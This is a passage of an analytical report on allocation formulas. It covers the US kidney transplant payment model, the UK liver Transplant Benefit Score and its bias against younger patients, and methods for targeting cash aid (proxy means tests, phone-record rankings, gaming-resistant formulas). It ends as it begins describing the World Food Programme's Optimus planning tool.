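|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 60 | Performing more transplants, relative to a target set for each hospital |
| Offer acceptance | 20 | Accepting more offers, relative to other hospitals or the hospital's own past |
| Graft survival | 20 | Having more transplanted kidneys that still work |

A hospital that scores above 60 receives

payment = (score − 60) ÷ 40 × $15,000 × number of Medicare transplants

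A hospital that scores 80 and performs 100 Medicare transplants receives $750,000. A hospital that scores between 40 and 60 neither receives nor owes money. From the second year, one that scores 40 or less owes CMS up to $2,000 per Medicare transplant.

Under the old survival test, a hospital could protect its record by declining a risky kidney. In the new model, declining one protects at most 20 of the 100 points and makes the other 80 harder to earn. The American Hospital Association worried that hospitals would instead accept poor matches. The points also don't discourage hospitals from withholding easy-to-match pairs from kidney exchange, because a swap within the hospital adds to its transplant count as well.

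CMS's *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026), the final rule published in June, revised the model from its second year onward.

| Feature | 2024 rule | December 2025 proposal | June 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk adjustment of graft survival | None | For a list of patient and donor characteristics | A modified version of the national registry's method |
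| Transplants that count towards payment | Patients in traditional Medicare | Considered adding Medicare Advantage, the private alternative | Both groups |
| Highest payment per transplant | $15,000 | Considered $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Minimum transplants a year to take part | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Telling Medicare patients when they become inactive on the list | Not required | Within 10 days | Within 10 days |

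Risk adjustment addressed the most serious complaint, that hospitals could improve their graft survival score by choosing healthier patients and refusing riskier kidneys. In 2024, CMS had considered adjusting for donor age, patient age and diabetes, but decided that those three factors were not enough. It went ahead without any adjustment, partly because hospitals could not owe money in the first year. The 2026 rule also excludes multi-organ transplants from the survival score, so hospitals need not avoid these complicated cases to protect it.

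Adding Medicare Advantage patients to the payment calculation corrected a different imbalance, because their transplants had helped a hospital's score but had not counted toward the number of transplants that CMS multiplied by the payment rate. The notice requirement lets patients find out that they cannot currently receive organ offers. CMS may also check whether hospitals tell Medicare patients how often organs have been declined on their behalf. This addresses the secrecy that made it easy for hospitals to decline organs under the survival test.

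The higher minimum is mainly a concession to small hospitals that struggled to meet the model's requirements, and it removed only one hospital. It does little to reduce the effect of chance on survival rates. At a hospital with 15 transplants in the first year, one failed graft lowers the rate by almost 7 percentage points, though the effect shrinks as transplants accumulate over the six years.

### What measures achieve and what risk adjustment can repair

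OPTN's record before 2007 suggests that a poor performer may face no consequences without outside measures. CMS argues that its 2020 measures made recovery agencies improve faster. The median donation rate rose 11 per cent from 2021 to 2023, compared with 2.6 per cent from 2017 to 2019. The median transplantation rate rose 7.3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in the earlier period.

The donation figure is better evidence than the transplantation rate because research pancreases affect it less. Miller and colleagues found that research pancreases grew from 1.5 to 7 per cent of counted organs between December 2020 and February 2023. That alone would raise the national organ count by about 6 per cent, so much of the improvement in the transplantation rate may not be extra transplants. It would raise the donor count by less than 3 per cent. Transplants did increase, by 4.6 per cent in 2022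 according to AOPO, which excluded research pancreases. But every agency came under the new measures at once, so there is no comparison group to show how much the measures contributed. AOPO (2026) notes that results depend on donor hospitals and transplant hospitals. The transplantation rate also counts an organ allocated out of sequence the same as one that went to the next patient on the list.

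The case for the survival test for hospitals is weaker. After adjusting for differences between patients and kidneys, Ng found little change in post-transplant deaths.

Better risk adjustment can remove some of the reasons to turn patients away. In the earlier example, suppose the patient is frail and has a 20 per cent risk of death, but the model has no measure of frailty and still predicts 10 per cent. Accepting the patient would then raise the hospital's average ratio from 1.39 to 1.41. If the model included frailty, accepting the patient would lower the ratio to 1.37.

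The hospital would still be taking a risk, because if the patient died, the ratio would be 1.58, still above the threshold. Sliding-scale payments, as in the IOTA model, reduce this risk because one death no longer decides whether a hospital passes or fails. Adjusting for too many factors can also make a measure less useful. The registry's analysts leave hospital characteristics out of the model because adjusting for them could hide the poor care that the measure is supposed to detect. CMS abandoned heavily adjusted measures for recovery agencies in 2020 because they could not show changes in performance. However well a measure adjusts for the risks of transplant patients, it counts patients who die waiting only if it includes the waiting list.

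## The British liver score and its five-year horizon

According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, the United Kingdom judges its liver scheme by survival from the day a patient joins the waiting list. This measure includes deaths before a transplant as well as after it, unlike the US survival test for hospitals. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by their Transplant Benefit Score. The score predicts how much longer a patient would live with the liver on offer than without a transplant, but it counts only the first five years, so it leaves out most of what a young patient stands to gain.

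### How the score works

Before 2018, livers went to the transplant centre in the donor's zone, and doctors there chose a patient mainly by need, measured with UKELD, a formula that estimates the severity of liver disease. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) records that a working unit began considering alternatives in November 2013. Its task was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. A year later it recommended ranking patients by benefit.

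The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the service considered three goals. They can favour different people, as these invented patients show:

| Patient | Expected years without a transplant | Expected years with one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Y | 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Z | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 |

Ranking by need puts X first, ranking by survival after the transplant puts Z first, and ranking by benefit puts Y first. In a simulation run before the launch, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most life-years.

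In words, the score is

TBS = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

In symbols, let S₁(t) be the chance that the patient is alive after *t* years with this liver, and S₀(t) the chance without a transplant. Measured in years, the score is then

TBS = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt

Each integral is the area under a survival curve, cut off at five years. (The British Liver Trust describes the score as a difference in the chance of being alive after five years, but published scores run above 1,000, which fits a number of days.)

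Every input to the British score is used to predict survival, unlike in a US composite score. The current policy lists 16 facts about the patient, including age, type of liver disease, blood test results and, for patients with liver cancer, the size and number of tumours. It lists six about the donor, such as age, diabetes and cause of death. Time spent waiting does not add to the score, because research found that counting it did not help with any of the three goals.

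The score applies only to livers from donors who died by brain-stem criteria, and only after emergency patients and some other groups have been considered. The scheme randomly reserves a tenth of the livers that reach this stage for people with "variant syndromes", conditions that justify a transplant but whose burden the survival models capture badly. These patients are ranked by waiting time. In the scheme's first 90 months, 2,389 livers went to patients selected by the score, a little over a third of all liver transplants from deceased donors.

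### What the cut-off leaves out

Suppose two patients, aged 30 and 60, would each live 1.5 years on average without a transplant, and neither would reach five years. With a transplant, both have a 95 per cent chance of surviving one year, and the chance of surviving five years is 84 per cent for the younger patient and 82 per cent for the older. These figures are close to the national averages of 95 per cent at one year and 83 per cent at five in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025* (2025). Suppose also that patients who survive five years live another 30 years on average if they had the transplant at 30, and another 12 if they had it at 60.

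| | Aged 30 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Score, in days | 1,116 | 1,101 |
| Gain over a lifetime, in years | 28.3 | 12.9 |

The patients' scores differ by 15 days despite a 15-year difference in lifetime gain. The older patient would get the liver if they were expected to die three weeks sooner without a transplant.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, point out that, as a further consequence, the score mostly measures need, although the old system was replaced to take survival after the transplant into account as well. About 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so almost every group has an expected survival of about 4.5 years out of a possible five, and that half of the formula hardly varies.

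The developers chose five years because they had no data for longer periods. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the aims as more life-years from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Life-years within five years are a proxy for the first aim, and a poor one for patients likely to live much longer.

### How far younger patients fall behind

Real patients of different ages rarely have the same predicted survival without a transplant. In 2024, Attia, Webb and colleagues modelled scores using the records of patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit. Of these patients, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the list.

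| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with one | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older group scored nearly twice as high at the same severity, and almost all of the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant. Seven patient groups quote the study in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). Some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with very severe disease.

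Extending the horizon to ten years would not reverse this ranking, and the younger patient would overtake the older only at about 20 years. This calculation uses the two sets of medians and keeps the assumption of 30 and 12 further years. It also assumes that 83 per cent of both groups survive five years with a transplant and that the risk of death without one stays constant. The older patient still leads at ten years because most transplant recipients of either age are alive between the fifth year and the tenth, and a few of the younger patients would have lived that long without a transplant.

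Waiting times changed in the direction expected from these scores. TechInformed, citing a BBC report, says patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60, and that the gap has since grown to more than 200 days. For younger patients as a whole it was 156 days. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. The Edinburgh figures suggest scoring that high was very hard for them but not impossible.

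### The prediction that cancer prolongs survival

The service built separate statistical models for patients with and without liver cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) reports that changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer", with everything else the same, raised the predicted survival without a transplant. This lowered the predicted benefit of a transplant, and patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in the scheme's first three years.

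Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the two models were trained on different populations, and that the patients with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could then look reasonable on its own, and the fault would appear only when somebody ran the same patient's data through both.

Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, arguing that young patients with cancer often have more stable livers and that an early transplant can go badly because the cancer returns. That could justify a lower average score for these patients, but it does not explain why cancer should lengthen the life of an otherwise identical patient. Prasad also wrote that, with too few livers, any change meant "causing harm to one to help another". That is also true of the decision to introduce the score.

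### Separating the horizon, the predictions and the ethics of age

The five-year cut-off is a fault in the objective, because the patients of 30 and 60 would score almost the same even if the predictions were perfect. Perfect predictions would remove the cancer error, which is a fault in the existing models. A lifetime horizon would make the formula match its stated aim, but those models would still treat cancer as a sign of longer survival.

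The gap between age groups in Edinburgh may reflect both a real difference in survival and bias in the data. Older patients probably do die sooner at the same UKELD, but a threefold difference is large, and Attia, Webb and colleagues warn of biases in the waiting-list data. One likely bias is that patients who get worse tend to receive a transplant, so nobody observes how long they would have lived without it. If this happened more often at some ages than at others, the models' estimates of how age affects survival would be wrong.

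Even if both faults were corrected, people would still disagree about values. Over a lifetime horizon, a patient of 30 would outrank almost any patient of 60, even if the older one had weeks to live and the younger could safely wait a year. Some people would accept this because the younger patient has more to lose. According to Trivedi, patients also argued that younger people were often born with liver disease, while older people more often developed it through drinking. Others think that each person facing death has an equal claim, whatever their age. The service sometimes makes such choices openly. In December 2026, it decided to give children higher priority for adult donor hearts (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026).

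The formula also compares receiving a liver now with never receiving one, although most patients who miss one liver are later offered another. In each year since 2018, between 59 and 74 per cent of new adult patients received a transplant within a year. The likelihood of a later offer is a reason to give the liver to the patient who cannot wait, since the other may live to receive the next one. This reason is weaker when the other patient is young, because waiting does not raise young patients' scores and they may not be offered a liver until they are very ill.

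### What the scheme improved

In the service's own evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. The Edinburgh study found that death rates became equal across age groups, which counts in favour of giving older patients more livers than before.

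Later results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. It was 10 to 11 per cent before the scheme. In the years afterwards, it ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, though the pandemic disrupted part of that period. One-year survival after transplant did not change significantly.

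The scheme introduced the score and replaced regional offers with a national list on the same day. National sharing alone would help very ill patients in regions with few donors, so these figures cannot show how much the formula contributed. When the waiting-time figures drew criticism in 2023, the service replied that it had to make tough choices to save as many lives as possible, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*. The fall in early deaths supports that reply, but a system can save more lives in the short term without gaining as many life-years as it could.

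### How patients found out, and what followed

In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned in an official consultation that the five-year cap "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why the developers did not act on the warning. The developers' 2024 paper lists the cap as a limitation but does not mention its effect on younger patients.

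The cancer problem took longer to find but was corrected faster. The service updated the models on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the launch, and The Lancet published the criticism in March 2023. In May 2023 the service also set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer.

Patients on the list were due to receive a letter about the scheme when it began, according to PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced*. But Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned of the score by accident. Her story was central to a Financial Times investigation in November 2023, which Narayanan and colleagues recount. Her liver doctors knew little about the algorithm, could not override it and could offer her no appeals process. When she asked the health service for an explanation, she was repeatedly told that she would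 not understand. She then found a web calculator built by the team of Ewen Harrison, one of the critics in The Lancet, which let her see how age changed the result without needing to understand the equations.

The service opened a formal review and surveyed patients in March 2025. The seven patient groups asked it to publish the calculation in a form people could understand, to look beyond five years and to count quality of life. Some patients had described years of exhaustion or constant itching, and a few had considered suicide. Such suffering affects the score only if it also changes predicted survival.

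PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft report that September, shows how far the reviewers were willing to go. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease often diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, endorsed these recommendations:

- a score based on need, with measures such as quality of life added to UKELD
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- extra points for groups that the score would otherwise disadvantage
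- an appeals process and a public calculator

A score based on need would remove the mismatch between the formula and its stated aim of maximising life-years by abandoning that aim. The 30- and 60-year-old patients in the example would still tie. But many younger patients would do better than they do now, because they would score the same as equally ill older patients instead of about 600 days lower.

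The review was complete by December 2025, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, named Ian Rowe, another of the Lancet critics, as one of two people to lead its implementation. The policy in force from October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, and *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in 2026, describes it as the current system. A replacement may be slow to arrive, since PSC Support notes that the service had left earlier agreed adjustments unimplemented for more than five years. The charity therefore wants hospitals to keep control of livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped. Doctors choose who receives these livers, and some have used them to help younger patients who miss out under the score.

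## Choosing which households receive cash aid

In poor countries, governments rarely know what applicants for cash aid earn, because most people farm or work informally and nobody records their income. Governments therefore predict poverty from facts they can check, much as the British liver score predicts survival from blood tests. The usual objective is to pay as many of the poorest households as the budget can cover.

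### How a proxy means test works

A proxy means test is a formula that predicts a household's living standard from visible traits, such as its roof or the number of children. Statisticians fit the formula to a detailed survey of a few thousand households, and staff then ask everyone else a short list of questions. Suppose a formula starts at $1.00 of daily spending per person, adds 40 cents for a metal roof and 60 cents for a motorcycle, and subtracts 10 cents for each child. A family with a metal roof, a motorcycle and three children scores $1.70. If the cut-off is $1.43, the family gets no aid, even if the motorcycle is broken and they live on $1.10 per person a day.

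Researchers count two kinds of mistake:

- exclusion error = poor households the programme misses ÷ all poor households
- inclusion error = better-off households it pays ÷ all households it pays

If a programme pays exactly as many households as there are poor ones, its exclusion error (the share of poor households it misses) equals its inclusion error (the share of recipients who are not poor), because each poor household it misses leaves a grant for a better-off one. Both errors are usually large. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a proposal for software that learns people's judgements about aid, cites a review by Kidd and Athias of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, in which the lowest exclusion error was 44 per cent.

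### Togo's ranking from phone records

Togo had no register of household poverty when the pandemic began. In April 2020 it launched Novissi, which paid about $20 a month by mobile phone. The first phase served people around the capital who were listed in the voter register as having an informal occupation, since lockdowns had stopped many of them from working. The government and the charity GiveDirectly then set out to reach the rural poor. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues describe the ranking they built for this second phase in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

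They used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. They surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers thought to live there and gave each a proxy means score. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict these scores from patterns of phone use, and used it to rank the other subscribers. The budget covered 29 per cent of people in these cantons, so they compared the rules by how many of the poorest 29 per cent each would miss.

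| Rule | Poor people missed in the 100 cantons | Poor people missed in a simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on their phones | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Informal occupations, as in the first phase | 78% | 76% |
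| Freshly fitted proxy means test | Not tested | 37% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |

In the rural programme, the phone ranking missed 13 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than the two geographic rules did. (*Poverty Mapping* (2026) gives the range as 4 to 21 per cent, but the 4 comes from the national simulation.) The first-phase rule did worse than a lottery at finding the poor. Its objective was to help people who had lost work, and informal workers are not the poorest people in Togo.

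The phone survey behind the rural figures did not measure consumption, so Aiken and colleagues had to use the proxy means score as the true measure of poverty, although it explains only about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. The phone model therefore predicts a proxy for poverty, and its errors in identifying people who are actually poor could differ from those reported.

Many poor people were never ranked. About 40 per cent of eligible voters tried to register, and 72 per cent of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. Of the registrations, 27 per cent had no matching phone history, often because the SIM card was new. If these steps were independent, and the ranking then selected 47 per cent of the remaining poor, Novissi would have reached about one poor person in ten. The steps overlap, so this estimate is rough, but even a perfect ranking would have left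 most of the poor without money.

In rural areas, women were also much less likely than men to own a phone (33 per cent compared with 71 per cent). Aiken and colleagues found that the ranking did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but their test covered only households with phone records.

The ranking also loses accuracy quickly. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the share of grants going to the poor fell by 10 to 14 per cent. That loss is nearly as large as the phone ranking's advantage over geographic targeting, so a government that reuses an old model may do little better than if it had targeted by geography.

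### Phone records, surveys and community choice

A proxy means test would probably have found more of Togo's poor, but the 37 per cent in the table assumes a formula fitted to current data. Formulas in actual use become less accurate each year. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller gap in Afghanistan, where phone records identified ultra-poor households nearly as well as survey measures of consumption and wealth did. Combining the two worked better than either alone.

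In 2025, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues compared three ways of identifying poor households in Bangladesh: phone records, a proxy means test, which estimates poverty from a household survey, and nominations by community members. The proxy means test was the most accurate, but ranking households by phone records was much cheaper. The better choice between these two depends on how many households a programme must screen. If a government has $1 million to cover both screening and grants of $100, and a survey costs $4 per household and directs 63 per cent of grants to the poor, while a phone ranking costs $20,000 in total and directs 50 per cent to them, the survey reaches more poor households only when the programme screens fewer than about 55,600 households.

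| Households to screen | Poor households reached with the survey | Poor households reached with phone records |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,040 | 4,900 |
| 100,000 | 3,780 | 4,900 |

Surveying 100,000 households costs $400,000 that could have paid for grants. Nowak summarises earlier research as finding that letting communities choose recipients reduces accuracy somewhat but increases legitimacy. Part of the apparent loss of accuracy may come from measuring it with a consumption survey, because neighbours may count illness or debt as poverty and the survey does not.

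### Hidden televisions and altered scores

Proxy means tests reward people for looking poor. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite two studies that measured the response.

Camacho and Conover examined the poverty score that determines eligibility for many social programmes in Colombia. After local officials learned the formula, scores began to bunch just below the cut-off. The manipulation was equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. They also report anecdotes of families hiding assets, and even borrowing and lending children, but these families would not have known exactly where their scores would land. The sharp jump at the cut-off suggests that someone who could calculate the score, as local officials could, was adjusting the answers.

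In Indonesia, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government to add a question about flat-screen televisions to the targeting census in randomly chosen provinces. Households there reported 16 per cent fewer of these televisions in a later survey. Television sales did not fall, so people seem to have hidden their sets rather than gone without. Such misreporting makes the formula less accurate, but it harms families less than a rule that leads them to give up something useful.

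### A formula that allows for gaming

Programmes usually respond to gaming by keeping the formula secret, dropping the traits that are easiest to fake, or refitting the formula to new data. Refitting can fail badly, as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) shows in a simulation designed to illustrate the danger. Each refit put weight on traits people had not yet learned to fake, people then responded to the new formula, and the average squared error swung between about 1,490 and 4,200. A formula that anticipated their response had an error of about 7.

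To test such a formula on real people, they built an app that recorded how 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi used their phones. The experiment had four steps:

1. In some weeks nothing depended on phone use, so the app recorded people's natural behaviour.
2. In other weeks the researchers paid randomly chosen participants for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each evening text.
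3. They used the responses to estimate how costly each behaviour is to fake.
4. They chose the formula that would predict best after people had responded to it.

The third step assumes that each extra unit of a behaviour is harder to produce than the one before, which gives

change in behaviour = reward per unit ÷ cost of faking

In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimate the cost at about 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. A reward of 1 cent per unit would therefore produce about 29 extra texts sent, two extra calls made or 0.9 extra calls received a week.

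For a formula with one predictor, the fourth step minimises the average of

[y − α − β × (x + β ÷ c)]²

Here y is the payment the person should get, x is their natural behaviour, β is the weight on that behaviour, c is how hard it is to fake, and α is a constant. An ordinary regression leaves out β ÷ c, the faked part of the behaviour.

If everyone faked by the same amount, the designer could restore the formula's accuracy by lowering α. But someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th, so high scores partly reflect skill at gaming. The new method reduces the weight on behaviours where these differences matter most. In the formula for predicting income, it cut the penalty for each text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 shillings and dropped texts received, but lowered the reward for each call made only from 0.625 to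 0.542 shillings.

In the last part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. Only some of them saw the formula. The table shows averages across all the characteristics. The error is the typical gap between what people received and what they should have received given their true characteristics.

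| Situation | Error of the standard formula | Error of the gaming-resistant formula |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The new method's protection against gaming costs 8 cents, or about 2 per cent, when nobody games the formula. When people knew the formula, the method reduced the error by 11 per cent. For income alone, the reduction was 5 per cent and could have been due to chance.

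Secrecy did work in the short run. Participants who had not seen the formula moved in the direction it rewarded 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for those who had. Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23 per cent, while switching to the resistant formula and disclosing it raised the error by only 9.3 per cent.

An aid programme should not simply copy these weights. The app paid people for seeming rich or clever, while applicants for aid want to seem poor, and participants responded less to penalties than to rewards. The formulas also used at most three behaviours and explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income. The method could transfer if a programme measured how hard each behaviour is for its own applicants to fake. It would be cheaper to ask people how easy each behaviour would be to fake. The researchers tried this with 171 people, whose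 guesses correlated only weakly (0.30) with the measured difficulty but still improved the simulated income formula.

### What rejected applicants object to

The drawbacks of disclosing a formula matter because people cannot contest one they have not seen. The 2023 Human Rights Watch report *Automated Neglect* examined Takaful, a World Bank-funded cash programme in Jordan that ranked families by 57 indicators. Applicants objected that owning a car or using a lot of electricity could count against a family struggling to buy food.

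An indicator that tracks poverty only on average can still belong in the formula, because dropping it might exclude even more poor families. But a family whose car makes them look richer than they are needs to know that the car counted against them, and needs someone who can correct the result. The Kenyan results suggest that a programme can explain its formula with a modest loss of accuracy, although nobody has tested this with payments large enough to live on.

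### The most deprived or those who gain most

All these comparisons assume that a programme should pay the poorest. In Jacobsen and Kohli's model, that choice is easy because a grant helps every poor person equally. In reality, one family may use a grant to start a business while a poorer one is too ill to work.

Haushofer, Niehaus and three colleagues studied this conflict with data from a GiveDirectly programme in Kenya. *Targeting impact versus deprivation*, a description of the project, reports that the charity gave eligible rural households one-time payments of about $1,000 and that the study covered 653 randomised villages. Almost 5,000 households answered surveys about their consumption, food security, income and assets.

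No survey can show how much a particular household gained, because nobody knows how it would have fared without the money. But the random choice of villages lets researchers compare similar households with and without a grant. The study used generalised random forests, a machine-learning method that searches for traits associated with larger gains. It predicted how deprived each household would be without aid and, separately, how much the household would gain from it.

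Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, conclude that choosing households by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive. The most deprived households were often not the ones with the most to gain. All the households had already qualified for the programme, so the finding concerns priority among poor households and does not support giving cash to rich ones.

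Welfare weights can reconcile the aim of helping the poorest households with the aim of helping those that would gain most. Suppose household P lives on $1 a day per person and a grant would add 20 cents, while household Q lives on $2 and would gain 50 cents. The α-fairness family weights small gains by the household's starting consumption raised to the power −α, so each cent P gains counts 2^α times as much as each cent Q gains.

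| α | P's weight relative to Q's | P's weighted gain | Q's weighted gain | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 50 | Q |
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 50 | Q |
| 2 | 4 | 80 | 50 | P |

The order changes at an α of about 1.32, where P's weight is 2.5 times Q's. A planner who would help P first even when Q would gain ten times as much needs an α above 3.3. Someone could reasonably hold this view, for example if they think the worst-off have a claim that does not depend on how well they can use the money. But an official who ranks households by deprivation adopts it even if they don't intend to.

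Ranking households by gain is also difficult because the result depends on the prediction method and on when the survey takes place. In an earlier version of their paper, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) found that a planner using simpler models could reach different conclusions. Timing matters because a family that buys a cow with its grant looks better off a year later, while one that spends the money on food straight away may not. Allocating aid by measured gains could therefore favour investment over relief, just as the liver score's five-year limit favours benefits that come early.

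### Inferring weights from past choices

The same arithmetic can run backwards. If a programme pays P before Q, and its goal is to maximise weighted gains, then

weight of P × gain of P ≥ weight of Q × gain of Q

If P would gain 20 cents and Q would gain 50, a programme that serves P instead of Q must give P at least 2.5 times Q's weight. A computer can search for the weights that best explain all the programme's choices, using estimates of every household's gain and a record of whom the programme served.

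Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight applied this method to PROGRESA, a Mexican cash programme, in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*. PROGRESA gave priority to indigenous households, which also benefited more from the programme than others did. After accounting for these larger gains, the researchers found that the programme's choices implied a lower welfare weight for indigenous households than for others, even though giving them priority looks like a preference for them.

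Mexican officials did not necessarily care less about indigenous people. They had no such estimates of who would gain, and they may have valued outcomes the researchers did not count. The inferred weights describe the priorities that a programme's choices imply, given a stated list of outcomes. They are most useful when they surprise officials, who then have to decide whether to change the formula or the list.

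### Caseworkers who depart from the rule

Staff who deal with families in person often have to choose, case by case, between the most deprived household and the one that would gain most from aid. In homelessness services, the rule may give priority to the most vulnerable household, while managers judge caseworkers by how many households stay housed. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can override the rule only a limited number of times and does so when a less vulnerable household would gain more.

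Suppose two cases remain and the caseworker has one override left. Half the time, the rule already picks the household that would gain more, so an override adds nothing. The other half of the time, an override adds 4 units of welfare on average. Saving the override for the last case is therefore worth 2 units on average, so the caseworker should use it now only if it would add at least 2 units.

How often a caseworker overrides the first case depends on how the gains vary. If an override that helps always adds 4 units, the caseworker overrides the first case half the time. If it adds 1 unit nine times in ten and 31 units the tenth time, the average gain is still 4, but the caseworker overrides the first case 5 per cent of the time. Multiplying all the gains by ten changes neither figure. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a wide class of distributions. A manager who sees few overrides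 therefore cannot conclude that caseworkers' judgement adds little, because the caseworkers may be waiting for the rare case where their judgement matters most.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from St. Louis, where caseworkers chose between emergency shelter and scarcer transitional housing. Overrides shifted towards a service when departures had freed places in it, as the model predicts. They were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to reconstruct the usual rule from past decisions. A caseworker following an unrecorded criterion would appear to be overriding the rule.

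### Privacy and paying whole villages

Ranking individuals requires information about them. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) lists the contents of phone records like those used for Novissi, including whom a person called, when, for how long and from near which tower. A grant for the poor also reveals that the recipient is poor to any neighbour who learns of it.

Jacobsen and Kohli study how far a programme can prevent the second kind of leak. They use differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's data barely changes what an algorithm releases. A person's own grant has to depend on how poor they are, so the standard can't apply to it, and they require only that one person's data have little effect on what everyone else is told. Their algorithm adds random noise to the count of people at each level of welfare and uses the noisy counts to set a slightly cautious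 cut-off. Each person then learns privately whether they fall below it.

This protection has only small drawbacks in large populations, and the strength of the privacy guarantee hardly affects whether it is better to rank individuals or to pay everyone in the poorest places. But the protection does not stop a neighbour from noticing new purchases, and the programme still has to collect the data.

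Paying every household in a chosen area avoids much of that data collection and can also reach more poor people. Suppose a programme has $100,000 for grants of $100, and 900 of the 1,000 households in the poorest village are poor. Paying the whole village reaches all 900. Screening 10,000 households across the district at $2 each leaves money for only 800 grants, so even a perfect ranking would reach fewer poor households. With a bigger budget, the programme would have to expand to villages with fewer poor households, and ranking households would become more worthwhile.

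Jacobsen and Kohli find that paying everyone in a place also does better when inequality between places is high and individual welfare is hard to predict. The Togolese results are consistent with the first condition. Across the country, where prosperous and poor areas differ greatly, the phone ranking missed only 2 percentage points fewer poor people than the better of the two geographic rules. Within the 100 poorest cantons, which are more alike, it missed 8 points fewer.

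## Planning food aid when the budget does not cover the need

Once an aid agency has chosen which households to help, it must decide what to send them, where to buy it and how to deliver it. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, plans much of this with software that searches for the cheapest way to feed everyone on its list. That objective only makes sense if there is enough money to feed everyone. In 2024 WFP asked for $21.1 billion and received $9.75 billion, according to Devex's *Already strapped for cash, WFP faces post-USAID future* (2025). Somebody therefore had to choose between giving smaller rations and feeding fewer people.

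### What Optimus minimises

WFP's nutritionists used to fix the contents of a food basket, and its logistics staff then looked for the cheapest way to supply it. Optimus, the planning tool that Peters, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *The Nutritious Supply Chain*, describe, makes these decisions together. It chooses:

- how many grams of each food a person gets per day
- whether to buy each food locally, in a neighbouring country or on the world market
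- which ports, warehouses and roads to use
- whether people receive the food itself or vouchers for local shops

Write R_k for the daily grams of food *k* per person, and a_kl for the amount of nutrient *l* in one gram of it. For every nutrient, the basket must satisfy

Σ_k a_kl × R_k ≥ daily requirement of nutrient *l*

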